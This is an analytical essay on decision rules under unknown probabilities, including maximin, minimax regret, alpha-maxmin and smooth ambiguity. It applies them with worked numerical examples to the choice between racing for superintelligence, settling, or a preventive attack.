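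Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and would race only if it expected others to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the others did. Verification could therefore be enough to sustain an agreement, and they expect it to work because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. Patell and Guest are less hopeful about verification, because inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole United States to rule out secret projects. Delaney notes that satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it is running.

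### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) draw on research into why states start preventive wars to assess the risk of an attack over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. After working through three scenarios, they judge the probability of war to be low. They also find that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting it. Their revised paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

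Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the framework from RAND's edition of the study. The pressure to attack depends on

- what shift in the balance of power leaders expect,
- how effective the available preventive strategies are,
- what those strategies cost, and
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

Preventive action is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last.

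The framework suggests one reason a monopolist might be the more likely attacker. A state that already has AGI may be better able to disable a rival's project and have less to fear from retaliation, so it might reach the 0.89 chance of success that prevention needs in the running example, which a state that is falling behind probably couldn't. This result is worrying for theories of deterrence in which the weaker side is the saboteur, although it concerns only which kind of attack is more likely, not how often either would happen.

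Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that if advisers persuade government leaders that AI will transform the world, those leaders may take its dangers seriously, but they may also come to see an attack as worthwhile.

One response is to make an attack less likely to succeed. The RAND study recommends data centres that are dispersed, hardened and redundant. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, go further and argue that the United States should prioritise resilience, including defences against AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AI development takes. If such defences raised the value of every bad outcome in the running example from 0 to 20, the worst value of the race would rise to 52, that of the doubtful settlement to 40 and that of the uncertain attack to 35. Even the attack that was certain to succeed, at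 45, would no longer beat the race. Resilience removes the case for attacking here, but it also leaves the settlement further behind the race, because the race has the greatest chance of ending badly and so gains most when bad outcomes become less bad.

### Shifting power and unknown odds

Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. The arguments for preventive action mostly concern the race and rest on an expected shift in power. Patell and Guest cite work by the political scientist Robert Powell in which such a shift leads to war even though both sides have complete information. The arguments in *Superintelligence Strategy* and *The Manhattan Trap* also depend on rivals being able to foresee dominance, and Burdette and Demelash's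 framework depends on what leaders expect. None of these arguments requires ambiguity aversion.

Unknown odds matter more in judging whether a promise will hold, whether sabotage would work, and where a rival's threshold lies. Patell and Guest think uncertainty makes peace easier to keep. A rival may doubt that decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is about to gain it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. If so, even modest reassurance might keep the rival from attacking.

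That works for a rival that averages over its doubts. Suppose it thinks each of the three conditions has a chance between 0.2 and 0.8, independently of the others. Using the midpoints, it would put the chance that all three hold at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 13%. A maxmin rival would judge leaving the American project alone by its worst case, which is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The uncertainty that reassures the averaging rival could therefore push the maxmin rival towards an attack, as fear of weapons that nobody could rule out helped push the United States towards invading Iraq in 2003. Friendly statements that improve the average would do little to reassure the maxmin rival. To hold back, it would need evidence that lowers the top of the range, such as inspections that make a secret project hard to hide, and it would have to doubt that its own attack would succeed at least as much as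 it distrusts the United States.

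## When every option could end in catastrophe

So far the running example has given a lost race, a broken promise and a failed attack the same value, 0. Each option could end far worse than that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that racing could lead to defeat, war, or humanity losing control of its own AI, which could mean extinction. Settlements can also go wrong. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), lists fourteen ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, some parties might move their work into secret programmes, or the apparatus that enforces the pause might push the world towards totalitarianism. An attack on a nuclear-armed rival could start a nuclear war.

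Suppose that each of these catastrophes is worth −1,000 on the scale where winning the race is worth 100.

| Option | Success | Failure | Catastrophe | Maximin rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Race | 100 | 0 (defeat) | −1,000 (loss of control) | −1,000 |
| Settle | 60 | 0 (broken promise) | −1,000 (a secret project loses control) | −1,000 |
| Preventive action | 45 | 0 (the attack fails) | −1,000 (nuclear war) | −1,000 |

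The worst outcome is equally bad under all three options, so maximin rates them the same and can't guide the choice. Changing the other numbers, such as raising the promised share from 60 to 99, makes no difference. Neither does strong evidence that catastrophe is very unlikely under one of the options, as long as it remains possible. A settlement with excellent inspections gets the same rating as one with none if a secret project could conceivably go undetected under either.

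### What precautions cost

Even when maximin picks an option, following it may be unwise. Sunstein, who uses AI as one of his examples, says that eliminating the worst case is a poor rule when it imposes high risks and costs, gives up very large benefits, or creates uncertain dangers of its own.

To illustrate the drawbacks of maximin, Sunstein imagines a society facing many hazards that might be catastrophic but have unknown probabilities. It also faces many that would be extremely bad but not catastrophic, some of them with a 90% chance of happening. Maximin requires the society to spend heavily on every hazard in the first group. Eliminating even one could use up the budget and leave nothing for the disasters that are 90% likely.

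Sunstein illustrates how maximin can sacrifice benefits by comparing an option that could yield 10 or −5 with one that could yield 15 or −6. Maximin favors the first because its worst outcome is one point better, even though the second option's best outcome is five points better, and however much those five points are worth. Whether that is sensible depends on what the numbers stand for, since the difference between −5 and −6 could be trivial or a matter of life and death. For AI, Sunstein thinks that eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

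The tie in the table comes from the uncertain dangers. Enforcing a ban on advanced AI might require worldwide surveillance, and nobody knows how likely that surveillance is to outlast its purpose.

Economists often object that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Sunstein rejects this objection when the probabilities are completely unknown, but accepts a version of it when they are known to fall within a range. If the chance of a terrible outcome were known to be between 0.02% and 0.05%, a regulator following maximin could still have to eliminate the danger at almost any price.

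Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, their possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule doesn't cause very large losses. For genuine catastrophes with unknown probabilities, including those from AI, he considers strong protective measures reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, but this assumes that one can tell which option is protective.

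### Counting the deaths from delay

Bostrom likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. To quantify the benefits that caution might give up, he notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 310 million over a five-year delay. Building superintelligence might kill everyone now alive, but they will all eventually die if no one builds it, so the worst outcome for them is death either way.

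The paper considers only people who already exist and looks for the policy that gives them the longest expected lives. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. If a launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching immediately is then better than never launching if

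(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

A real decision would also involve timing. Waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, but people die in the meantime. Write *p*₀ for the risk today, *r* for the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ for the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. In Bostrom's basic model the best delay, in years, is

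(1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. With an initial risk of 50%, the formula recommends launching at once if safety work reduces the risk by only 1% a year, because waiting achieves too little. It recommends a delay of about nine years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and about four if it falls by half each year.

Bostrom also tries versions in which people discount the future, or value each extra year of life less than the one before. These usually lengthen the delay, but long delays remain best only when the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. In another version, researchers learn fastest once they have a working system to study. The best plan is then often to build that system quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This plan is compatible with a limited settlement, and Bostrom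 suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both sides might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period.

Most of these calculations treat the risk as known. In one version the planner doesn't know it and gives equal weight to seven levels from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. Sunstein calls this fallback arbitrary, and it can determine the result. In the simple choice between launching now and never launching, a 50% risk gives launching an expected 700 years of life, far more than the 40 from never launching. A maxmin planner who couldn't exclude the 99% level would value launching at 14 years and refuse to launch.

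In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom's paper for leaving out future generations, who were central to much of Bostrom's earlier work. Haggstrom also argues that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and doubts that most would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom does not discuss consent either, which Haggstrom thinks should come from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

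Haggstrom also points out that in the model, an immediate launch is sometimes the best choice even at a 95% risk of doom. In the basic version, this happens only if safety research makes almost no progress, so waiting can't improve the odds much. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Haggstrom sees this as a way to avoid responsibility for a conclusion that policymakers might take literally.

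Leaving out future generations matters most for the tie. Extinction would prevent all later lives, but the deaths of everyone now living would not if they left descendants. An actor that cares about those descendants therefore has a reason to treat extinction as the worse outcome. A permanent ban could also deprive future people of a great deal, but they would exist and might be able to lift it.

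### Ways to break the tie

When the worst outcomes are equal, an actor could compare the next-worst, and keep moving up until the options differ. In the table above, the next-worst outcome is 0 for every option, so the actor has to compare successes. It then chooses the race because that option has the best possible outcome, even though the rule is meant to be cautious. If a broken promise still left the actor with something worth 20, the actor would settle under the same rule.

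The result also depends on how finely the actor divides the outcomes. Rendall and colleagues treat war and loss of control as separate dangers of racing. If the table listed them separately, the race would have two outcomes worth −1,000 and would rank below the settlement. But listing the disasters of a failed pause separately would lower the settlement's rank again.

Maxmin offers a better way out because it uses whatever is known about the probabilities. Let *c* be the highest admissible chance of catastrophe under an option and *V* the option's worst expected utility if no catastrophe happens. Assuming that these two extremes can occur together, the option's rating is

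(1 − *c*) × *V* − 1,000 × *c*.

In the running example, *V* is 40 for the race and 60 for a settlement with a firm promise. If the chance of catastrophe could be as high as 4% for the race and 2% for the settlement, their ratings are about −2 and 39, so the actor settles. If the settlement's upper limit rises to 6%, its rating falls to about −4 and the actor races. When catastrophe is this bad, each added percentage point of risk lowers an option's rating by more than 10 points, so a small disagreement about the upper limits can outweigh everything the actor knows about its chance of winning. If the actor can't rule out certain catastrophe under either option, the two tie again.

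In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) shows how much can depend on the endpoint of a range. Gan considers a regulator that wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe from a leading AI laboratory and also limit how far the laboratory falls behind schedule, so that a rival can't overtake it. The regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is, so it can guarantee both limits only if they hold at every level of productivity it can't rule out.

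In Gan's numerical scenario, the laboratory must cut the risk from its final model by a factor of about 57. This would take at least 17 months if all of its computing power went to safety research at the estimated productivity, and the deadline allows 30 months for all development. The laboratory can therefore meet both the risk target and the deadline only if productivity is at least 57% of the estimate. If the regulator can't rule out productivity of half the estimate, it can't guarantee both, however it divides the laboratory's computing power. If the lowest productivity it considers possible is 21% above the required minimum, a workable policy is for the laboratory to do safety research first and then follow its original development path. At that productivity, the total risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% is a judgment from an example by the AI Futures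 Project rather than a measurement.

Worst-case reasoning can still give definite advice about pace. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology whose dangers become clearer as people scale it up and as time passes. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast the technology can grow, gives the best worst-case guarantee over all the ways this learning might happen.

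### Which catastrophes count

An actor could also ignore catastrophes that are too far-fetched. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply a worst-case rule only to realistic threats. Sunstein points out a puzzle here, since anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability. He suggests that people may sometimes know that a chance is trivial without being able to be more precise.

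But the choice of threshold can reverse the advice more than once. Suppose the settlement's worst danger is permanent subjugation, worth −300, with a chance of up to 10%, and the race's worst danger is extinction, worth −1,000, with a chance of up to 4%. The promise is otherwise firm, and an actor using maxmin ignores any catastrophe whose highest admissible chance is below its threshold.

| Threshold | Catastrophes that count | Race | Settlement | Maxmin chooses |
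|---:|---|---:|---:|---|
| 15% | Neither | 40 | 60 | Settlement |
| 5% | Subjugation only | 40 | 24 | Race |
| 1% | Subjugation and extinction | −2 | 24 | Settlement |

Lowering the threshold from 15% to 5% makes the actor race, and lowering it again to 1% makes it settle, even though the facts about the world are the same in every row. An adviser could therefore get the answer they wanted by arguing only about the threshold.

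The period over which the actor measures the risk also matters. The AI Futures Project has suggested limiting each leading company to a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. Gan calculates that a 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% over a year. This risk would be below a 5% threshold if the actor measured it by the month, but well above it if the actor measured it by the year.

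Finding a neutral party to set the threshold is hard. Rendall and colleagues cite the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that American actors have largely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which has privileged information and an interest in competitive policies. People may also underestimate unfamiliar dangers. James Fearon has questioned how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of, and seems to treat this as a reason for discounting the threat. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger.

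Even if actors agreed on a threshold, they would still have to judge how bad each catastrophe is. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials who find defeat unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. In the example above, an actor that considered subjugation as bad as extinction would value the settlement at −46 and race even with the 1% threshold. The harm from losing control is also the key variable in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models competing states using game theory. A moratorium becomes possible in the model when that harm is greater than the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy.

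### Limiting the damage on every path

The remaining approach is to make the catastrophes less severe. Frelinger and Mueller present their AGI Rideout strategy as a way to avoid strategic disaster and keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it. They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues for putting resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy.

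*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* lists other measures besides protecting data centres. A government could strengthen cybersecurity, prepare for disaster recovery, and train people to keep essential services running when systems are damaged. It could also preserve its ability to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to get away with a strike.

Suppose such measures halved the loss from each catastrophe in the example. If only subjugation counted, the race would be worth 40 and the settlement 39. If both catastrophes counted, the race would be worth only 18 and the settlement still 39. An actor that settled would give up at most one point at any of the three thresholds, so the argument about which catastrophes are plausible would matter much less.

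It is easier to imagine halving the damage from a cyberattack or a war than from extinction. Dispersed and hardened data centres could help a country survive a rival's attack, but they would offer little protection against a superintelligence that its developers could no longer control, and might make it harder to switch off.

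## Regret, weighted and smooth rules

In the running example, where a settlement guarantees a share worth 60 and a race offers a 0.4 to 0.9 chance of winning 100, maxmin gives no weight to chances above 0.4. Someone who thinks a government should also consider the victory it might be giving up can use several other rules. These also allow for unknown odds, but they often lead to different choices about whether to race, both from maxmin and from one another.

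### Minimax regret

The American statistician Leonard Savage proposed the best known of these rules in 1951. An option's regret in some state of the world is the gap between what the actor gets and what the best available option would have given it in that state. In symbols, the regret of option *f* in state *s* is

R(*f*, *s*) = max over *g* of *u*(*g*(*s*)) − *u*(*f*(*s*)),

where *g* runs over all the options. The actor finds the largest regret of each option and picks the option for which that number is smallest. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, preferred the word "loss", partly because "regret" suggests that people always find out what they missed. A government that settled might never learn whether it would have won, but it could still use the rule.

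With a firm share, the regrets are as follows.

| Option | If the actor would have won | If it would have lost | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Race | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Settle | 40 | 0 | 40 |

In this case, the actor settles. More generally, for a share worth *S*, the largest regret from racing is *S* and the largest regret from settling is 100 − *S*, so the actor settles if *S* is at least 50.

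An expected-utility actor that thought winning and losing equally likely would use the same threshold. The range of 0.4 to 0.9 doesn't affect the threshold, because this version of the rule uses only the two outcomes. Sunstein's objection to assuming equal chances without evidence therefore applies here too, even though the rule has no explicit probabilities.

Savage gave an example of the odd choices minimax regret can produce. Offered an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970, a person following the rule tosses a coin to decide whether to accept, though almost anyone would bet against it. The person tosses a coin because mixing options can lower the largest expected regret. In the running example, an actor that races with probability 0.4 and otherwise settles has a largest expected regret of only 24, whereas under maxmin a coin toss between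 the race and the firm share gained nothing. A government could hardly hold a lottery on whether to race, but slowing only part of its programme might have a similar effect.

An actor that knows the range can apply the rule to probabilities instead of outcomes. For each admissible prior *p*, it compares an option with whatever has the highest expected utility at that prior:

R(*f*, *p*) = max over *g* of EU*ₚ*(*g*) − EU*ₚ*(*f*).

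If the chance of winning is 0.4, the race is worth 40 and the actor regrets racing by 20. If the chance is 0.9, the race is worth 90 and the actor regrets settling by 30. Racing has the smaller maximum regret, so under minimax regret the actor races. It would settle only for a share *S* worth at least 65, the value at which the regret from racing, *S* − 40, equals the regret from settling, 90 − *S*. Expected utility at the midpoint probability of 0.65 gives the same threshold. An actor that rejected the midpoint as arbitrary could therefore adopt minimax regret and still make the same choice.

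The actor could also compare each option with what it would have chosen had it known the outcome, and then average those regrets using each prior. The largest average regret is 0.6 × 60 = 36 for racing and 0.9 × 40 = 36 for settling, so the two tie. Savage showed that the choice between these two benchmarks doesn't matter when every probability is admissible, but it clearly can when the range is narrower. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) develops a version of the second method in which some priors count for more than others. If the actor considered only the two ends of the range and gave 0.9 half the weight of 0.4, the weighted regret of settling would drop to 18 and the actor would settle.

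### Why use regret at all?

The economist Charles Manski has done much to revive the minimax-regret rule. In *Econometrics for Decision Making* (2019), he argues that an option's largest regret measures how much worse a decision can be because of ignorance. If that number is small, the option is nearly as good as the best one, whatever the truth is. Maximin doesn't guarantee this. In common kinds of medical trial, a planner using maximin ignores the results, while one minimising maximum regret comes close to choosing whichever treatment did better.

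Regret also handles some disasters more sensibly than maximin does. Suppose a third country might lose control of its AI, causing everyone a loss of 1,000 whatever the actor does. Every option is equally bad if that happens, so the disaster causes no regret and drops out of the comparison. Under maximin, a tiny difference between the options in the disaster state could decide the choice. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, see this as a main attraction of regret for people who plan infrastructure. They also compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios. Minimising the largest regret led to an average cost of 0.329, compared with 0.343 for minimising the largest cost.

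Catastrophes that depend on the actor's choice are harder to handle. If the race, the settlement and the attack could each end in a catastrophe worth −1,000, they rank equally under maximin, but racing ranks first under minimax regret. The worst regret from racing is 1,060, when the actor loses control of its AI but could have had a share worth 60. The worst regret from settling or attacking is 1,100, when that choice ends in catastrophe but the actor could have won the race, worth 100. Racing ranks first only because its alternatives are less attractive than victory, which is a poor reason to risk extinction.

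Savage found the rule acceptable only when, roughly, the recommended option's largest regret is quite small compared with the losses other serious options might bring. He expected this mostly where people can easily gather evidence before they act. The running example doesn't meet that condition, because the largest regrets are 40 and 60 over outcomes, or 20 and 30 over probabilities, so even the better option could turn out to be a serious mistake.

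### How an extra option can change the choice

With a doubtful promise and a preventive attack that is certain to succeed, there are four cases to consider.

| Option | Win, promise kept | Win, promise broken | Lose, promise kept | Lose, promise broken | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Race | 0 | 0 | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| Settle | 40 | 100 | 0 | 45 | 100 |
| Preventive action | 55 | 55 | 15 | 0 | 55 |

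"Win" and "lose" here mean what would have happened in a race. The actor attacks, but the largest regret of attacking is only 5 lower than that of the next-best option. If the attack might fail and leave the actor with nothing, the largest regret of attacking rises to 100 and the actor races. Over the probability ranges, the actor races whether or not the attack is certain to succeed. Even when it is certain, the largest regrets are 20 for racing, 60 for settling and 45 for attacking.

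Regret depends on what else the actor could have done, so adding an option that the actor doesn't want can change its choice among the others. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this as a serious objection in 1954, since it violates a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

In the earlier example, the actor accepts the firm share worth 60 when it compares outcomes. Now an adviser proposes an all-out race that removes safeguards and commits the whole economy to the project. This race is worth 130 if the actor wins and −40 if it loses.

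| Option | Regret if it would have won | Regret if it would have lost | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All-out race | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary race | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Settle | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The actor rejects the all-out race, but it now prefers an ordinary race to the settlement. Savage compared this reversal to telling a butcher that, since he has geese, you'll have a duck instead of a chicken or a ham. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that such a reversal can't happen under maxmin expected utility, because adding or removing actions doesn't change how the remaining ones rank.

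Savage accepted that the reversal would be absurd in a rule for finding the best option, but replied that nobody claimed minimax regret was such a rule. It was a rule of thumb for cases where "best" is too vague to be useful. He also thought the reversal less strange in a group. For example, a banquet committee about to agree on chicken might compromise on duck after hearing that goose was available. The comparison fits governments, which often decide by committee, but it does more to explain the reversal than to justify it.

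Manski instead argues that a violation of the condition matters only if it makes people worse off. He adds that when minimax regret selects a single option, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. The ordinary race in the table meets this standard, and it beats the settlement if the actor would have won. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that one can't judge a rule by such conditions without looking at the context of the decision.

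The objection is more worrying in an AI race, because the people who draw up the options may want a particular answer. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is best in even one scenario, adding a suitably designed alternative can get it chosen. They also show that any rule that weighs regrets continuously must allow such reversals unless it amounts to minimising expected cost with some fixed probabilities. Comparing each option with the median result instead of the best one makes manipulation harder, but the rule is then no longer ordinary minimax regret.

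*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) examines several versions of the rule and treats failures of independence as the sign that a decision maker perceives ambiguity. As Anderson and Zachary describe Stoye's conditions, one useful safeguard is that adding an option can't affect the choice among the others if some existing option is at least as good in every scenario. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a similar condition. Under such a condition, a preventive attack worth 45 couldn't affect the choice between racing and a firm share worth 60, but the all-out race could, because the adviser said it would be worth 130. Anyone using the rule should look hard at claims like that, even when they concern options that nobody intends to take.

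### Weighing the worst case against the best

A simpler way to give the best case some influence is to average it with the worst. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested doing this with outcomes, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. Alpha-maxmin does it with expected utilities:

V(*f*) = α × (lowest expected utility of *f*) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility of *f*).

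The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and measures pessimism. At 1 the rule is the same as maxmin.

In the running example, the race is worth 40α + 90(1 − α), or 90 − 50α. This equals the firm share of 60 when α is 0.6, so an actor more pessimistic than that settles and a less pessimistic one races. If the actor ignored the range of probabilities and applied Hurwicz's rule directly to winning and losing, it would settle at any α above 0.4.

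If the promise is in doubt, settling is worth 60 − 30α, which is less than the value of the race at every level of pessimism α between 0 and 1. Preventive action that is certain to succeed is worth 45 and overtakes the race only when α reaches 0.9. If its chance of success could be anywhere between 0.6 and 1, it never overtakes the race.

The legal scholar Daniel Farber recommends alpha-maxmin for regulation. His paper *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (2022) responded to White House guidance, then almost twenty years old, on how American agencies should weigh costs and benefits. Agencies were supposed to present alternative scenarios when they couldn't estimate probabilities, but the guidance included little on how to build the scenarios or use the results. Farber worried that potential catastrophes therefore got too little attention, and he gave runaway AI as an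 example of one whose likelihood is hard to quantify because it has no precedent.

Farber would have officials answer three questions:

1. What is the best outcome plausible enough to consider?
2. What is the worst?
3. How optimistic or pessimistic should they be in balancing the two?

Suppose one model predicts that a decision will do $1 billion of harm and another predicts $10 billion. Leaving aside the uncertainty within each model, an official with an α of 0.7 would count the harm as $7.3 billion. Politicians, journalists and the public could follow this calculation and argue about the 0.7. Farber considers this an advantage over hiding a value judgment in technical analysis.

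Farber calls the result an "α-precautionary principle". Unlike most versions of the precautionary principle, it guards against losing the benefits of the best case as well as against suffering the worst. If the possible benefits are enormous, officials will be fairly neutral towards uncertainty unless their α is very high. This matters for AI, where both extremes may be very large. In the earlier example, the chance of catastrophe could be as high as 4% for the race and 2% for a firm settlement, which makes their worst expected utilities about −2 and 39. If the chance could also be zero for both, their best expected utilities are still 90 and 60. An actor then settles when α is at least about 0.43, which requires less pessimism than when catastrophe was impossible.

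The three questions still require judgment about probabilities. Answering the first two means deciding what is plausible enough to count, and that threshold can reverse the advice. Answering the third can amount to giving a probability. In the choice between the race and a firm share, an actor with an α of 0.6 behaves as if it put its chance of winning at 0.6, and an α of 0.5 gives the midpoint, 0.65. An official who names a degree of pessimism has therefore estimated the odds for this decision, even if they refuse to do so explicitly. Farber presents the rule as one of several tools for clarifying an analysis and doesn't claim that it finds the right answer.

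### The smooth ambiguity model

Maxmin and alpha-maxmin use only the ends of a range. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that uses every prior the decision maker considers relevant. The smooth ambiguity model rates an option by

V(*f*) = Σ μ(*p*) × φ(EU*ₚ*(*f*)).

Here μ(*p*) is the weight on each prior *p*, and the weights sum to 1. φ is an increasing function applied to the option's expected utility under that prior. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility using the weighted average of the priors. If φ is concave, so that each further unit of expected utility adds less, the actor dislikes spread in expected utility across the priors and is ambiguity averse.

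Suppose the government trusts two intelligence agencies equally, and one puts the chance of winning at 0.4 while the other puts it at 0.9. The race's expected utility is 40 by the first estimate and 90 by the second. With a logarithmic curve, the government averages ln 40 and ln 90 and gets ln 60, so it values the race the same as a certain utility of 60. The next table also shows the result if the government spreads its weight evenly over every chance from 0.4 to 0.9.

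| Curve φ(*x*) | Race, with weight only on 0.4 and 0.9 | Race, with weight spread evenly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Straight line, *x* | 65 | 65 |
| Square root, √*x* | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| Logarithm, ln *x* | 60 | 63.3 |
| Reciprocal, −1/*x* | 55.4 | 61.7 |

If only the two extreme chances count, the actor rejects a share worth 60 with the square-root curve, is indifferent with the logarithm and accepts with the reciprocal. Economists commonly use all three curves to describe ordinary attitudes to risk, so an ordinary degree of aversion is enough to change the actor's choice. But if the weights are spread evenly, it races under all three. Its choice therefore depends on both how much it trusts the extreme estimates and how much it dislikes disagreement between them.

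Klibanoff and colleagues measure aversion at a point on the curve by −φ″(*x*)/φ′(*x*), just as economists measure risk aversion. Multiplying by *x* gives relative aversion, which is 0.5 for the square root, 1 for the logarithm and 2 for the reciprocal. With evenly spread weights, the actor becomes indifferent between the race and the share when relative aversion reaches 3. As aversion increases without limit, the rule approaches maxmin. With weight only on the two extreme chances, a relative aversion of 10 lowers the value of the race to about 43, close to maxmin's 40.

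A settlement that rests on a doubtful promise does no better under this rule. If the actor gives equal weight to a 0.5 chance and a certainty that the other side keeps its word, the settlement is worth about 44, 42 or 40 under the three curves. Under all three, the race is worth more than the settlement and more than an attack with a certain value of 45. The attack overtakes the race only when relative aversion reaches nearly 7. Experiments and surveys could test whether officials are that averse.

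The model's main attraction is that it separates what an actor believes from how it feels about uncertainty. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that maxmin does not, because a wider set of priors could mean either poorer information or a more cautious temperament. The distinction would be useful in a dispute about AI, since better information might persuade a government that disagrees about the evidence but do little to persuade one that dislikes uncertainty.

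The drawback is that the actor needs a weight for every prior. Farber thinks this makes the rule hard to apply, and that it best suits cases where people know all the possible models but not which one is correct. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives the rule another theoretical foundation and studies the special case of a decision maker who believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. This helps with repeated events, but a race for dominance may happen only once, and its outcome would not show whether the probability had been 0.4 or 0.9.

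### Penalties and good-enough results

Variational preferences allow an actor to consider pessimistic priors without taking them all equally seriously. The actor adds a penalty *c*(*p*) to an option's expected utility under each prior, with a larger penalty for a less plausible prior, and then takes the minimum:

V(*f*) = min over *p* of [EU*ₚ*(*f*) + *c*(*p*)].

The penalty makes a far-fetched prior less likely to determine the rating. If the penalty is zero for every admissible prior and infinite for all others, the rule is maxmin.

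In the running example, suppose the penalty is zero at a 0.65 chance of winning and rises steadily to 10 at 0.4. The race is then worth 50, and the actor settles. If the penalty rises to 22 instead, the race is worth 62, and the actor races. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) combines doubt about which model is right with the worry that every model is somewhat wrong. An actor in an AI race has good reason to share that worry, but it would still have to decide how large to make the penalties.

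Robust satisficing aims instead to do acceptably well across many possible futures. It comes from the study of policy under deep uncertainty, including Robust Decision Making, a method developed at RAND. Analysts run a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and look for policies that rarely do badly. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes a study by Robalino and Lempert that tested carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a combination of the two in 1,611 possible futures. The combination could do better than taxes alone if, for example, people differed in their preferences and could learn about new technologies by using them.

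RAND's researchers define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on what counts as small. In the running example, if a regret of 20 counts as small, racing qualifies at every admissible chance of winning, while settling qualifies only up to a chance of 0.8. But if "good enough" means an expected utility of at least 50, settling for the firm share always qualifies, while racing qualifies only if the chance of winning is at least 0.5.

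Mogensen and Thorstad also ask whether the method relies on the probabilities it was meant to avoid, since counting the futures in which a policy does well treats them as equally likely. They say the method was partly inspired by Martin Starr's rule, under which a person who knows nothing about the odds picks the option that is best for the largest share of possible probabilities. Settling for the firm share is best for 60% of the chances from 0 to 1, but racing is best for 60% of those from 0.4 to 0.9. Their other challenge is to explain why an actor should stop at "good enough" if it could look for the most robust option.

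### The rules compared

The table below compares the main rules. The first two columns of results concern a choice between racing and a firm share. The other two add preventive action and make the promise doubtful. The smooth rules put equal weight on the two ends of each range.

| Rule | Smallest firm share accepted | Firm share worth 60 | Doubtful promise, attack sure to succeed | Doubtful promise, attack may fail |
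|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at the midpoints | 65 | Race | Race | Race |
| Maximin | 0 | Settle | Attack | Tie |
| Maxmin | 40 | Settle | Attack | Race |
| Minimax regret over outcomes | 50 | Settle | Attack | Race |
| Minimax regret over probabilities | 65 | Race | Race | Race |
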